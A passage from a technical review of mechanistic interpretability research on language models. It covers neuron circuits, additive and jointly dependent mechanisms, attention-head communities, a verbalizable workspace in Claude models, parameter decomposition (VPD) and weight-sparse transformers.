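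Arora and colleagues then repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' best-known cases, prompting Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Haiku, the graph had shown the model first identifying Texas and then its capital, Austin. The neurons in Llama formed six groups matching those in the Haiku graph, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activity changed the model's answer in a way that fitted the group's role. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model output the capitals of other states. On 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

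This is useful evidence that the two-step reasoning isn't a product of the CLT, since a different model and different units gave similar results. It would be stronger if an automatic method had produced the groups. After the researchers had excluded 12 neurons by hand, the tracing method returned 257, and they picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful, already knowing which groups Lindsey and colleagues had reported. Some of the labels are also imprecise. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un".

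This neuron circuit also leaves part of the computation unexplained, because the researchers did not explain what the other 234 neurons contribute to the answer. These neurons have automatically written descriptions, and they are easier to investigate than the error nodes that hold the unexplained part of the computation in a graph built from a dictionary. A researcher can trace a neuron's inputs, which an error node doesn't have, and ablate the neuron on other prompts. But a description of when a neuron activates doesn't explain what it contributes to a particular answer, so researchers still have to work that out. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to cluster neurons and describe them automatically.

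There are far more connections than neurons to describe. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed around 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness on the agreement task. RelP also treats attention patterns as fixed when it assigns credit, so neuron circuits, like Anthropic's graphs, leave out how those patterns are computed. The neurons that matter also vary greatly between prompts, so describing the circuit for one question about Dallas may save little work on the next task.

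Whether dictionaries are worth using despite their error therefore depends partly on how much easier they are to read than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that their CLTs did better than neurons on every measure, including interpretability. However, they set every neuron below a chosen activation to zero, which introduces an error that the neurons don't otherwise have. Arora and colleagues object that the proper comparison would keep all the neurons and rank them by their effect on the output, but they don't report how readable their 200-neuron circuits are compared with CLT graphs of the same prompts.

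## Behaviours carried by many components together

Some behaviours depend on so many components that no small circuit explains them. In an additive behaviour, many components each push the output a little towards the right answer, and only the total matters. In a jointly dependent behaviour, the components have an effect only in combination. An additive behaviour needs a long explanation, but its components can be studied separately, whereas a jointly dependent behaviour can't be understood that way.

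Researchers can test whether components contribute additively to a behaviour by checking whether the effect of ablating them together equals the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. For example, if four components together raise the logit difference by 4 and their contributions are additive, the drops from ablating each one alone will sum to 4.

| Arrangement | Loss from ablating one | Sum of the four separate losses | Loss from ablating all four | Gain from restoring one after ablating all |
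|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each component adds 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| All four are needed | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Any one is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Only the additive arrangement in the first row passes the test. The second row shows pure joint dependence, where the separate losses add up to more than the joint loss. The third row shows the backup arrangement, where they add up to less. Comparing removal with restoration, as in noising and denoising, is a useful second check.

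### Arithmetic as a collection of partial rules

Two 2024 studies of models that are now old describe behaviours that look additive. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models, the largest being Llama3-70B, complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". They did most of their analysis on Llama3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

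The circuit looked simple at the level of heads and MLP blocks. A few heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP blocks from layer 16 onwards produced the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Inside those MLP blocks, however, reproducing the behaviour required about 200 neurons per layer, or 3,200 for each of the four operators. Roughly 45% of the neurons that were important for an operator were important only for that operator.

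Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active on subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Several such rules together can pick out the answer, though none does so alone. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The logit of 158 then rises the most, because 158 is the only number that fits all three rules.

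In this example, each neuron adds 1 to the logit of 158 whatever the others do, so the effects on the logit are additive. But ablating the third neuron leaves 158 tied with 168 and 178, and ablating either of the others also leaves a tie, so each neuron could look indispensable if we measured accuracy. A test for additivity therefore needs to use logits or another score without a sharp threshold.

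Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 neurons into types of rule, then ablated one type at a time. On prompts where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. They attribute the modest drop partly to the other rules, which still supported the right answer. Ablating neurons of several types whose rules applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

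The model's mistakes also suggest that the neurons' combined contribution matters. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but together these neurons contributed slightly less to the correct answer's logit.

None of these experiments compares a joint effect on the logits with the sum of separate effects, so they don't establish that the whole computation is additive. Some of it probably isn't, because neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often write information that later neurons use, and such chains tend to produce interactions. The evidence that effects add is strongest at the last step, where many neurons promote overlapping sets of answers. The attribution graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku later showed a similar pattern.

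### Factual recall as a sum of separate mechanisms

For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", a model could look up the one fact it needs. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that Pythia-2.8B does something less selective. They identified four mechanisms:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as Italy or Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries.
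- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLP blocks promote many answers of the requested type.

If the subject heads add 2 each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 each to "Italy", "France" and "Spain", then "Italy" has the highest total, 4, although each group adds just as much to at least one other word.

Both kinds of head promote wrong answers as well as right ones. Subject heads promote "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. Relation heads promote much the same list of cities whichever country's capital the prompt asks for, and patching the strongest relation heads did not lower performance on average. Because the heads promote these wrong answers, other facts about the subject and other answers of the right type rank high in the model's output.

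Chughtai and colleagues classified the heads by converting each head's output directly into logits and splitting the result by the tokens the head had read. In a subject head, the subject accounts for at least ten times as much of the contribution to the correct answer as the relation does. The finding is that the heads' contributions differ in kind and that most are insufficient alone. Their additivity is not a finding about this model, because every component writes to the same residual stream and so direct contributions to the logits always add up, apart from normalisation.

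Earlier in the model, the mechanisms are less independent. The relation can influence where a subject head attends, and information about the subject spreads to the relation's tokens before the mixed heads read them. Ablating those earlier steps might well reveal interactions between the mechanisms. The researchers also have preliminary evidence that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

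They argue more broadly that a researcher's choice of score can hide a whole mechanism in an additive behaviour. For example, the logit difference used for indirect object identification (IOI) ignores any component that raises the logits of both names equally, even one that helps the model decide to output a name. A library of circuits built on similar scores would omit such a mechanism every time.

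### A community of heads that copies repeated text

Conditional co-ablation, which looks for backups, requires someone to say which heads to remove first. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (a different Wang from the lead author of the IOI study), found candidate groups from a model's weights, before choosing any behaviour or running any prompts. The method scores how well the directions that one component writes match those that a later component reads:

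C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the earlier component writes, and R is the matrix through which the later component reads. ‖ ‖ measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score C is 0 if the later component reads nothing that the earlier one writes, and 1 only if both use the same single direction. A pair of heads has three scores, because the earlier head can affect the later one's queries, keys or values.

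Of the 28,512 connections between heads in GPT-2 small, Wang kept the 1,051 that scored unusually high for their type and the distance between their layers. A standard clustering algorithm divided the connected heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained the model's five strongest induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and two of the three name movers from the IOI circuit. The algorithm grouped the induction heads together in all ten runs.

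To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict the copy only from the original tokens, so the drop in its loss from the first block to the second measures copying. This drop was 12.4 nats in the intact model. Wang then fixed the outputs of sets of heads at their averages and compared each set with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer.

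| Heads ablated | Copying lost | Median of random sets | Highest random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Head L4H11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The largest excess is between L4H11 and the other 24 heads. Ablating them separately removes a total of 15.4% of the copying, but ablating them together removes 72.9%, which is 57.5 points more. L4H11 attends to the previous token and has the strongest connection into the keys of every induction head. Some of the 24 can plausibly supply a similar signal when L4H11 is missing, but the experiment doesn't identify which ones. The 24 heads look unremarkable when ablated without L4H11, since ablating one random set did more damage.

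The interaction between the five induction heads and the rest of the community has the opposite sign. Their separate effects sum to 133.7%, which is 39 points more than their joint effect. We would expect this if the induction heads use signals from the rest of the community. Some overlap was also unavoidable, since a model can hardly lose much more than 100% of its copying.

Wang states that the whole community destroys far more than the sum of its parts. That is true if we divide it into three parts, whose effects sum to 76.2%, but not if we divide it into two. The same 30 heads can therefore look redundant or mutually dependent, depending on how an analyst groups them. Copying in GPT-2 small involves both redundancy and mutual dependence, and a single comparison with a sum can't distinguish them.

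In GPT-2 medium, ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7% of the copying. Ablating the rest of their 47-head community removed 75.4%, and ablating the whole community removed 93.4%, compared with about 2% for matched random sets. A researcher who ablated only the five strongest heads would have concluded that they barely mattered.

The results are harder to interpret in some other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads. Ablating it removed 97.1% of the copying, while ablating equally large sets of heads from outside it removed 2.9%. Membership in the community therefore matters, but a list of 443 heads explains little. In GPT-Neo-125M, ablating random sets from outside the community removed 63.5% of the copying, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence.

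Wang ablated only the community containing the induction heads, because its function was known in advance. The functions of the other communities remain unknown. A high score means only that two heads could communicate, not that they do so on any particular text. Still, researchers can use the method to choose sets of heads to test together without searching through every combination.

### Synergy between heads

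In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used information theory to look for joint dependence. Two signals are redundant if each provides the same information, and synergistic if some information is available only from both together. Their example of synergy is depth perception, because neither eye alone gives the full three-dimensional picture.

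One study measured the size of each attention head's output at every step of a 100-token response, using prompts from six kinds of task. For every pair of heads, it then computed how much information persisted over time in redundant or synergistic form. Pairs were mostly synergistic in the middle layers and mostly redundant in the early and late layers. This pattern appeared in models from several families. In Pythia-1B, it was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so it doesn't follow from the architecture alone.

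The researchers also ablated heads, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the models' output more than ablating heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads or to the most redundant ones.

These ablations show that the synergistic heads are important, but showing that they depend on one another would require comparing the effect of ablating them together with the effects of ablating them separately. Middle-layer heads might simply matter more, so random heads from the same layers would be a better control. Measuring the size of an output also ignores its direction, so two heads could have outputs of closely related sizes that represent unrelated things. This kind of synergy is a statistical relationship between the heads' activities, whereas Aghilar and colleagues measured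 how much heads increased one another's contribution to reducing the model's error.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for using such measurements to decide when to call a property emergent. It acknowledges that a full decomposition over all units is intractable, which is why the study of heads measured only pairs. Measuring only pairs can miss three-way interactions like the one in Aghilar and colleagues' puzzle. So far, the experiments support only the narrower claim that pairwise synergy between heads emerges during training.

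### A shared workspace found from the top down

Researchers can also start from a general property of the model and look for representations that have it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, takes this approach. Its name comes from a neuroscience theory that specialised brain processes share a small amount of information through a common workspace. The researchers looked for something with a similar function in Claude models and took no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

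They began with the representations that a model could put into words. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

where h is the residual stream. The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to one context. Combining J(ℓ) with the matrix that turns the final stream into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activating the direction for "spider", for example, tends to make the model more likely to say "spider" now or later.

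These directions also matter for reasoning steps that the model doesn't put into words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "spider" active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. These swaps took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answers themselves, which suggests that the "spider" direction doesn't just encode the answer.

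Many different computations could use the same direction. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France made the model give China's capital, language and continent. In a broader test with 16 kinds of question, the right answer for the new concept was the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. These results are good evidence that computations share directions, but also that this sharing has limits. Swapping number words often failed, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the method doesn't find the directions the model uses for them.

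About 25 of the shared directions were meaningfully active at a time, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Their influence was larger than this share suggests. The researchers built separate representations of the unspoken steps in 90 two-step questions and split each into a part along the shared directions and a remainder. Exchanging the part along the shared directions changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the shared directions.

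Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on the directions for particular words. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, replacing the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed which language it named and which author it gave as an example, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, had little effect on sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions, but badly damaged translation, summarising and multi-step reasoning.

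### Whether a list of circuits would have revealed it

A list of heads and MLP blocks would probably not have revealed the workspace, because the workspace is a set of directions that many components use, not a group of components. Circuits made of features come closer to revealing it. In the attribution graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" is an intermediate step that later features use. But the graph doesn't show that "Texas" belongs to a limited set of representations that the model can report, hold in mind on request and use for unrelated questions. Showing that would require comparing many circuits described with the same features, and testing what the model can do without those features.

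We still need the circuits to explain what happens between the workspace's contents. If we know that "spider" is active, we know what one part of the computation passes to another, but not how the model worked out "spider" or got from there to 8. Arithmetic shows how the two levels might fit together. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the workspace at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. Collections of partial rules like those in Llama3-8B could carry out each step, and the workspace could pass on the results, though nobody has shown both in the same model.

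These experiments also do not establish whether the workspace is additive or jointly dependent. Removing ten directions at once shows that the group matters, but researchers would also have to remove each one separately to find out whether their effects add.

A complete set of virtual weights might have revealed the workspace without a list of tasks. The Anthropic researchers report that the workspace directions connect more broadly than other directions with the model's weights, both before and after them. An analyst could in principle search for features with unusually many connections, but interference weights would distort those counts, and the analyst would first need a reason to look for shared directions.

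## Decomposing a model so that the pieces can be recombined

Most circuit methods find the parts that matter for one task or prompt, but don't establish whether those parts will fit together with parts found for others. Two newer approaches address this from the start. Goodfire split the weights of a trained language model into pieces, and trained the pieces so that the ones a prompt doesn't need can be kept or removed without changing the output. OpenAI trained new models in which most weights are zero, so circuits have fewer connections through which they can affect one another.

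### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A transcoder imitates part of a model with a wider network of a different form, so it can reproduce the right activations through steps the model doesn't take, as unfaithful CLT features do. Parameter decomposition instead treats all of a model's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors called parameter components, each meant to implement one mechanism. The sum of any subset of these components is a set of weights that the original architecture can run.

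*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to apply parameter decomposition to a whole language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, is abbreviated VPD because APD already stood for attribution-based parameter decomposition, a 2025 method whose components were each as large as the model itself. APD's successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), used much smaller components and tested them by random removals, which Shi and colleagues credit with reducing both the computation and the sensitivity to settings. Before VPD, both methods had recovered known mechanisms from toy models, and other researchers had applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

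VPD trains its components to meet four requirements:

- Parameter faithfulness. The components add up to the model's weights.
- Minimality. As few components as possible matter for the output on any one input.
- Mechanistic faithfulness. On any input, every set of components that includes the ones that matter is enough to reproduce the model's output.
- Simplicity. Each component does as little computation as possible.

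### How VPD works

VPD first writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, and a remainder Δ:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V, and writes one direction, U. For an input x, it computes the dot product of V and x and multiplies U by the result. With V = (1, 0), U = (0, 2) and x = (3, 5), the dot product is 3 and the output is (0, 6). Each subcomponent is therefore a rank-one matrix. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so VPD can separate mechanisms that are in superposition. Training keeps Δ small, and VPD always treats it as unnecessary.

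A second network then reads the model's activations in every layer and predicts a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent at each token. A value of 1 means the model needs the subcomponent at that token, and a value of 0 means removing it, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged. A subcomponent is active at a token if its importance there is above 0.

To test these predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

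m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m is always 1 and the subcomponent stays in place. If g is 0, m equals r, so the subcomponent can be absent, complete or anything in between. VPD runs the model with the altered weights and penalises any difference from the original output.

Nobody can test every combination of values for r, so VPD tests some drawn at random and others chosen by an adversary, an optimisation procedure that adjusts r step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. SPD used only random values. Bushnaq and colleagues found this too lenient, because an adversary could still find combinations that made the output worse than random guessing.

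Two further penalties encourage minimality and simplicity. One rises with the total importance of all subcomponents, so it discourages marking too many as active. But it doesn't favor separating two circuits that fit into one subcomponent, for example because they write along the same direction and the model never uses them together. The other penalty therefore grows slightly faster than the number of tokens n on which a subcomponent is active, roughly as n · log₂(1 + n). A subcomponent active on 100 tokens incurs a penalty of about 666, while two active on 50 tokens each incur about 567 in total, so splitting the circuits reduces the penalty.

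### Why inactive pieces must be removable in any combination

Suppose an analyst has explained the output on one prompt, x₁, with a set of subcomponents S₁, and the output on another, x₂, with a set S₂. Joining the two explanations means keeping every subcomponent that is in either set. For this to work, the joint set has to give the right output on both prompts:

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

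Here f(x | S) is the output on x when the model contains only the subcomponents in S. Some members of S₂ are inactive on x₁. The joint set restores these but still leaves out other inactive subcomponents. Adding a third explanation restores a different selection. The explanations can therefore be combined freely only if restoring any such selection leaves the output unchanged. Most circuit tests remove everything outside the circuit at once, so they check only one selection.

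Explanations that are each correct for one input can give the wrong output when combined. Suppose a model has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input, and its only training inputs are 1 and 3. Someone could split the weight into three components, 2, 2 and −2, which add up to 2, and claim that only the first matters for the input 1 and only the second for the input 3. Each explanation gives the right output on its own input, but combining them makes the weight 4, so the output for the input 1 becomes 4 instead of 2.

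Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general version of this trick. One could invent a component for each training input that reproduces the model's output on that input alone, then add one more component so that they all sum to the model's parameters. The result would be parameter-faithful and extremely sparse, but only as a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. The any-combination requirement rules it out, because the component invented for one input would disrupt the output on others.

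The requirement also exposes components that cancel each other. If one component raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all inactive components together could wrongly count both as inactive. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, so VPD must count both as active.

VPD can miss backups because it never removes active subcomponents in these tests. Suppose either of two subcomponents is enough for the right answer, and having both makes no difference. VPD could mark one as active and the other as inactive and still satisfy the requirement. The resulting explanation would account for the output on ordinary prompts, but it would wrongly imply that removing the active subcomponent breaks the behaviour. An account built by joining such explanations could therefore miss the kind of self-repair that occurs in the IOI circuit.

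### When small amounts of noise add up

Taken literally, the requirement is too strict for a model that uses superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a toy model that has more circuits than neurons and uses only a few of those circuits on any input. Each unused circuit adds a little noise to the output, through the same kind of overlap that creates interference weights. Some of the noise is positive and some is negative, so most of it cancels.

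An adversary can prevent this cancellation. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their total typically has a magnitude of about 1. If the adversary removes only the circuits that add −0.01, the total becomes about 50, which could easily change the model's answer. Under the strict requirement, thousands of circuits would then count as active even though the model isn't using them.

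To avoid this, VPD's evaluation makes the adversary use the same removals for every sequence in a batch. Random noise differs between texts, so removals that make the noise add up on one text should do little harm on most others. A systematic flaw in the decomposition would do harm on many texts, so the restricted adversary could still find it.

### The decomposition of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer transformer they trained themselves. It has 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Training the decomposition left only about 10,000 of these in use, with an average of 205 active at each token.

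They then measured how well the model predicts text with different selections of subcomponents. The last column gives the fraction of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents present | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
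| Active ones, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Active ones only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Running the model with only its active subcomponents raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which is about the loss the original model had an eighth of the way through training. As a rough comparison, when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features was inserted at one layer of GPT-4, the equivalent figure was 10%.

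The decomposition is simpler than the model on each token, but not overall. Each subcomponent contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 10,000 subcomponents in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. A global account would need short descriptions of what the subcomponents do, because a list of their values would be about as long as a list of the weights.

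Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders they trained on the same model. When they replaced all four MLP blocks, VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active units, under all three ways of counting units. However, VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, whereas the transcoders had been trained to reproduce activations at each layer. When the researchers trained all the methods on the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, but it still did better when they evaluated the methods on an objective other than the one used in training.

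VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. To measure this, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out.

As a transcoder's dictionary grows, it often splits a general feature into narrower ones, so the list of features depends partly on how many the researcher allowed. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD eight times as much capacity, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than the one above, whereas the transcoders used nearly all their extra features. A stable number of pieces would make explanations easier to combine, although it doesn't guarantee that two decompositions contain the same pieces.

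### Attention spread over several heads

Circuit researchers usually treat an attention head as one unit, even though several heads may share a computation. VPD splits a whole layer's query and key matrices at once, so a subcomponent can span all the heads in the layer. The score that determines how much a head attends to a position is then an exact sum over pairs of subcomponents:

score in head h = sum of (activation of query subcomponent) · (strength of the pair in head h) · (activation of key subcomponent)

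The activations depend on the text, but the strength depends only on the weights and the distance between the two positions, so researchers can compute it without a prompt, as with a virtual weight. Layer 1 (counting from 0) has six heads and uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, so there are only 720 pairs to examine.

One of these pairs makes the heads attend to recent tokens. Both subcomponents are active on more than 96% of tokens, and in several heads they are strongest at short distances. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no visible effect of this kind. Analysing heads individually would have found one "previous token head" and might have missed that other heads perform part of the same computation.

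The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair makes heads attend to the last boundary in the text. Other pairs detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". These detectors are imprecise, so a verb late in a text may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace what later layers do with the information, so their explanation of why these heads attend where they do is less complete than their description of where they attend.

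### Small circuits that pass ordinary tests

The adversary greatly changes the circuit found for a single prompt. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction with and without an adversary, then measured the probability of "her" under two conditions.

| Search method | Size of circuit | "her" with only the circuit present | "her" when an adversary chooses what else is present |
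|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to understand. Four of its subcomponents detect that "princess" is female and carry this information to the next word, and the other two detect the verb "lost" and promote pronouns. The circuit also gives the right answer for "The lady lost", a prompt that wasn't used to find it. But it leaves out whatever keeps the rest of the model from predicting other words, so it fails when the adversary restores some of the subcomponents it omits.

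A second prompt, "< u , v", which the model completes with ">", shows that testing a circuit in isolation can give a wrong prediction. Ablating a group of layer 1 attention subcomponents in the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Ablating the same group in a 158-part circuit, with everything else absent, left the probability at almost exactly 1, which wrongly suggested that the group was irrelevant.

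Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same problem, because the methods that found them used no adversary. This is plausible, but some of the 144 additional subcomponents may matter only under combinations that would never arise in practice. The larger circuit is also not fully robust, and the researchers did not try to explain all of it.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar circuit for "The prince lost", with 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the "princess" circuit. Joining the two circuits would give a set of 215 subcomponents. Running both prompts on that set would be a small, direct test of whether the explanations can be combined. They say that researchers could in principle extend this process from single prompts to whole tasks and eventually to the entire model.

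### Editing the model by hand

If the subcomponents are separate mechanisms, changing one should have a limited and predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" after an opening such as a colon. They could not just change what it predicts after every colon, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

Six subcomponents in the layer 2 MLP block were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon. When the direction that one of them writes was replaced with the one that promotes "o", and the direction it reads was left unchanged, "o" became much more likely in emoticons without any further training.

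Conventional fine-tuning still did better than the manual edit when it had enough data. The researchers trained a small adjustment to the same matrix on 947 examples, and it had fewer side effects both near emoticons and in other text. With only ten examples, the trained adjustment had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers also chose this task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it. The edit shows that one subcomponent can be changed predictably, but it is weak evidence about behaviours that involve 150 of them.

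### How much robustness is enough

VPD only partly meets its own requirement. The table shows how far, in KL divergence, the adversary could push the model's output from the original as it took more optimisation steps. A KL divergence of 0 means the two sets of predictions are identical.

| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
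| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the divergence uses the original model's predictions as its reference, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. The last two results would then be much worse than guessing, even though the adversary could remove only subcomponents that VPD had marked as wholly or partly unnecessary.

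Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a decomposition should be robust to the combinations people will actually use, but that complete robustness is neither necessary nor desirable. Suppose someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that are active on biology texts. That selection is very unlikely to match the pattern of noise on an unrelated text. If it did, the edited model would probably go wrong only on that text. They think it is reasonable to accept such rare errors in exchange for a much shorter description.

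This is a good reply to the toy case, in which the adversary exploits noise on a single input, but it is less convincing as a defence of the measured results. In the evaluation, the adversary had to use the same removals for all 128 sequences in the batch, which was meant to stop it from exploiting such noise, and the divergence still reached 40.2. With tens of thousands of values to adjust, the adversary may have fitted the noise in that batch to some extent. Applying the same removals to new text would show how much of the damage is systematic. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is achievable.

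The reply is stronger for joining explanations, because nobody chooses the joint sets to do damage. Random removals raised the loss by only 0.13. Joining the explanations of a very large number of prompts would bring back nearly all the subcomponents, and the full set works almost perfectly. The uncertain cases are accounts that cover a few tasks and are still much simpler than the model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest directing the adversary towards combinations of subcomponents that are active on other texts in the batch, which are close to the sets that joining would produce. They say it is not yet clear whether their decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations.

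### What remains local in VPD

Even a robust set of subcomponents would not be a complete explanation, because it shows which weights matter but not how they produce the output. Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients to build attribution graphs, which trace influence between subcomponents. Each graph applies to only one prompt, and nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Gradients can also underestimate influence that passes through attention. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one position, small changes have little effect, even if a large one would matter. A global account would need rules for how subcomponents interact on any input, and the researchers have only begun to study these.

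VPD is also limited in how it groups subcomponents into larger parameter components, because it searches only for those that are active at the same token. An induction head uses its query at one position and its key at another, so VPD could fail to group the two. The researchers rarely used the grouping, since most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

VPD also relies on differences in when the model uses its mechanisms. It can find a mechanism that is active on almost every token, as it did with attention to recent tokens. But if two mechanisms were always active together, the penalties would do little to separate them.

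The network that predicts causal importance has roughly 540 million parameters, judging from its published dimensions, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A global account would need an understandable rule for when each subcomponent matters, and at present that rule is contained in a network that nobody has interpreted.

Shi and colleagues point out that the decomposed model is also one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models for which public dictionaries exist. To reduce the computation, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) introduces a version that recovers only the mechanisms a model uses on a chosen set of data. This would suit a researcher studying one behaviour, but it would bring back part of the original problem for a global account, because researchers who decomposed the same model on different data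 would have to show that their pieces fit together.

### Training models with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of the analysis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, so the model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

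Researchers compared sparse language models, in which most weights are zero, with ordinary ones on 20 simple tasks. Each task requires the model to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss below a fixed level when they replaced everything outside it with average values. The circuit's units were as small as single neurons and single numbers in an attention head, and each non-zero weight between units counted as a connection. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss. Removing a circuit also badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

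The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections. An early MLP block computes two numbers. The first detects an opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the output.

The other connections of such a circuit determine how easily it could become part of a larger account. This circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that its four main parts have to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found it by following the weights, without first choosing a task. They are less optimistic about a circuit that determines whether the model closes one or two nested lists. Its six main parts have 283 connections, and parts they left out of their simplified description have another 1,217.

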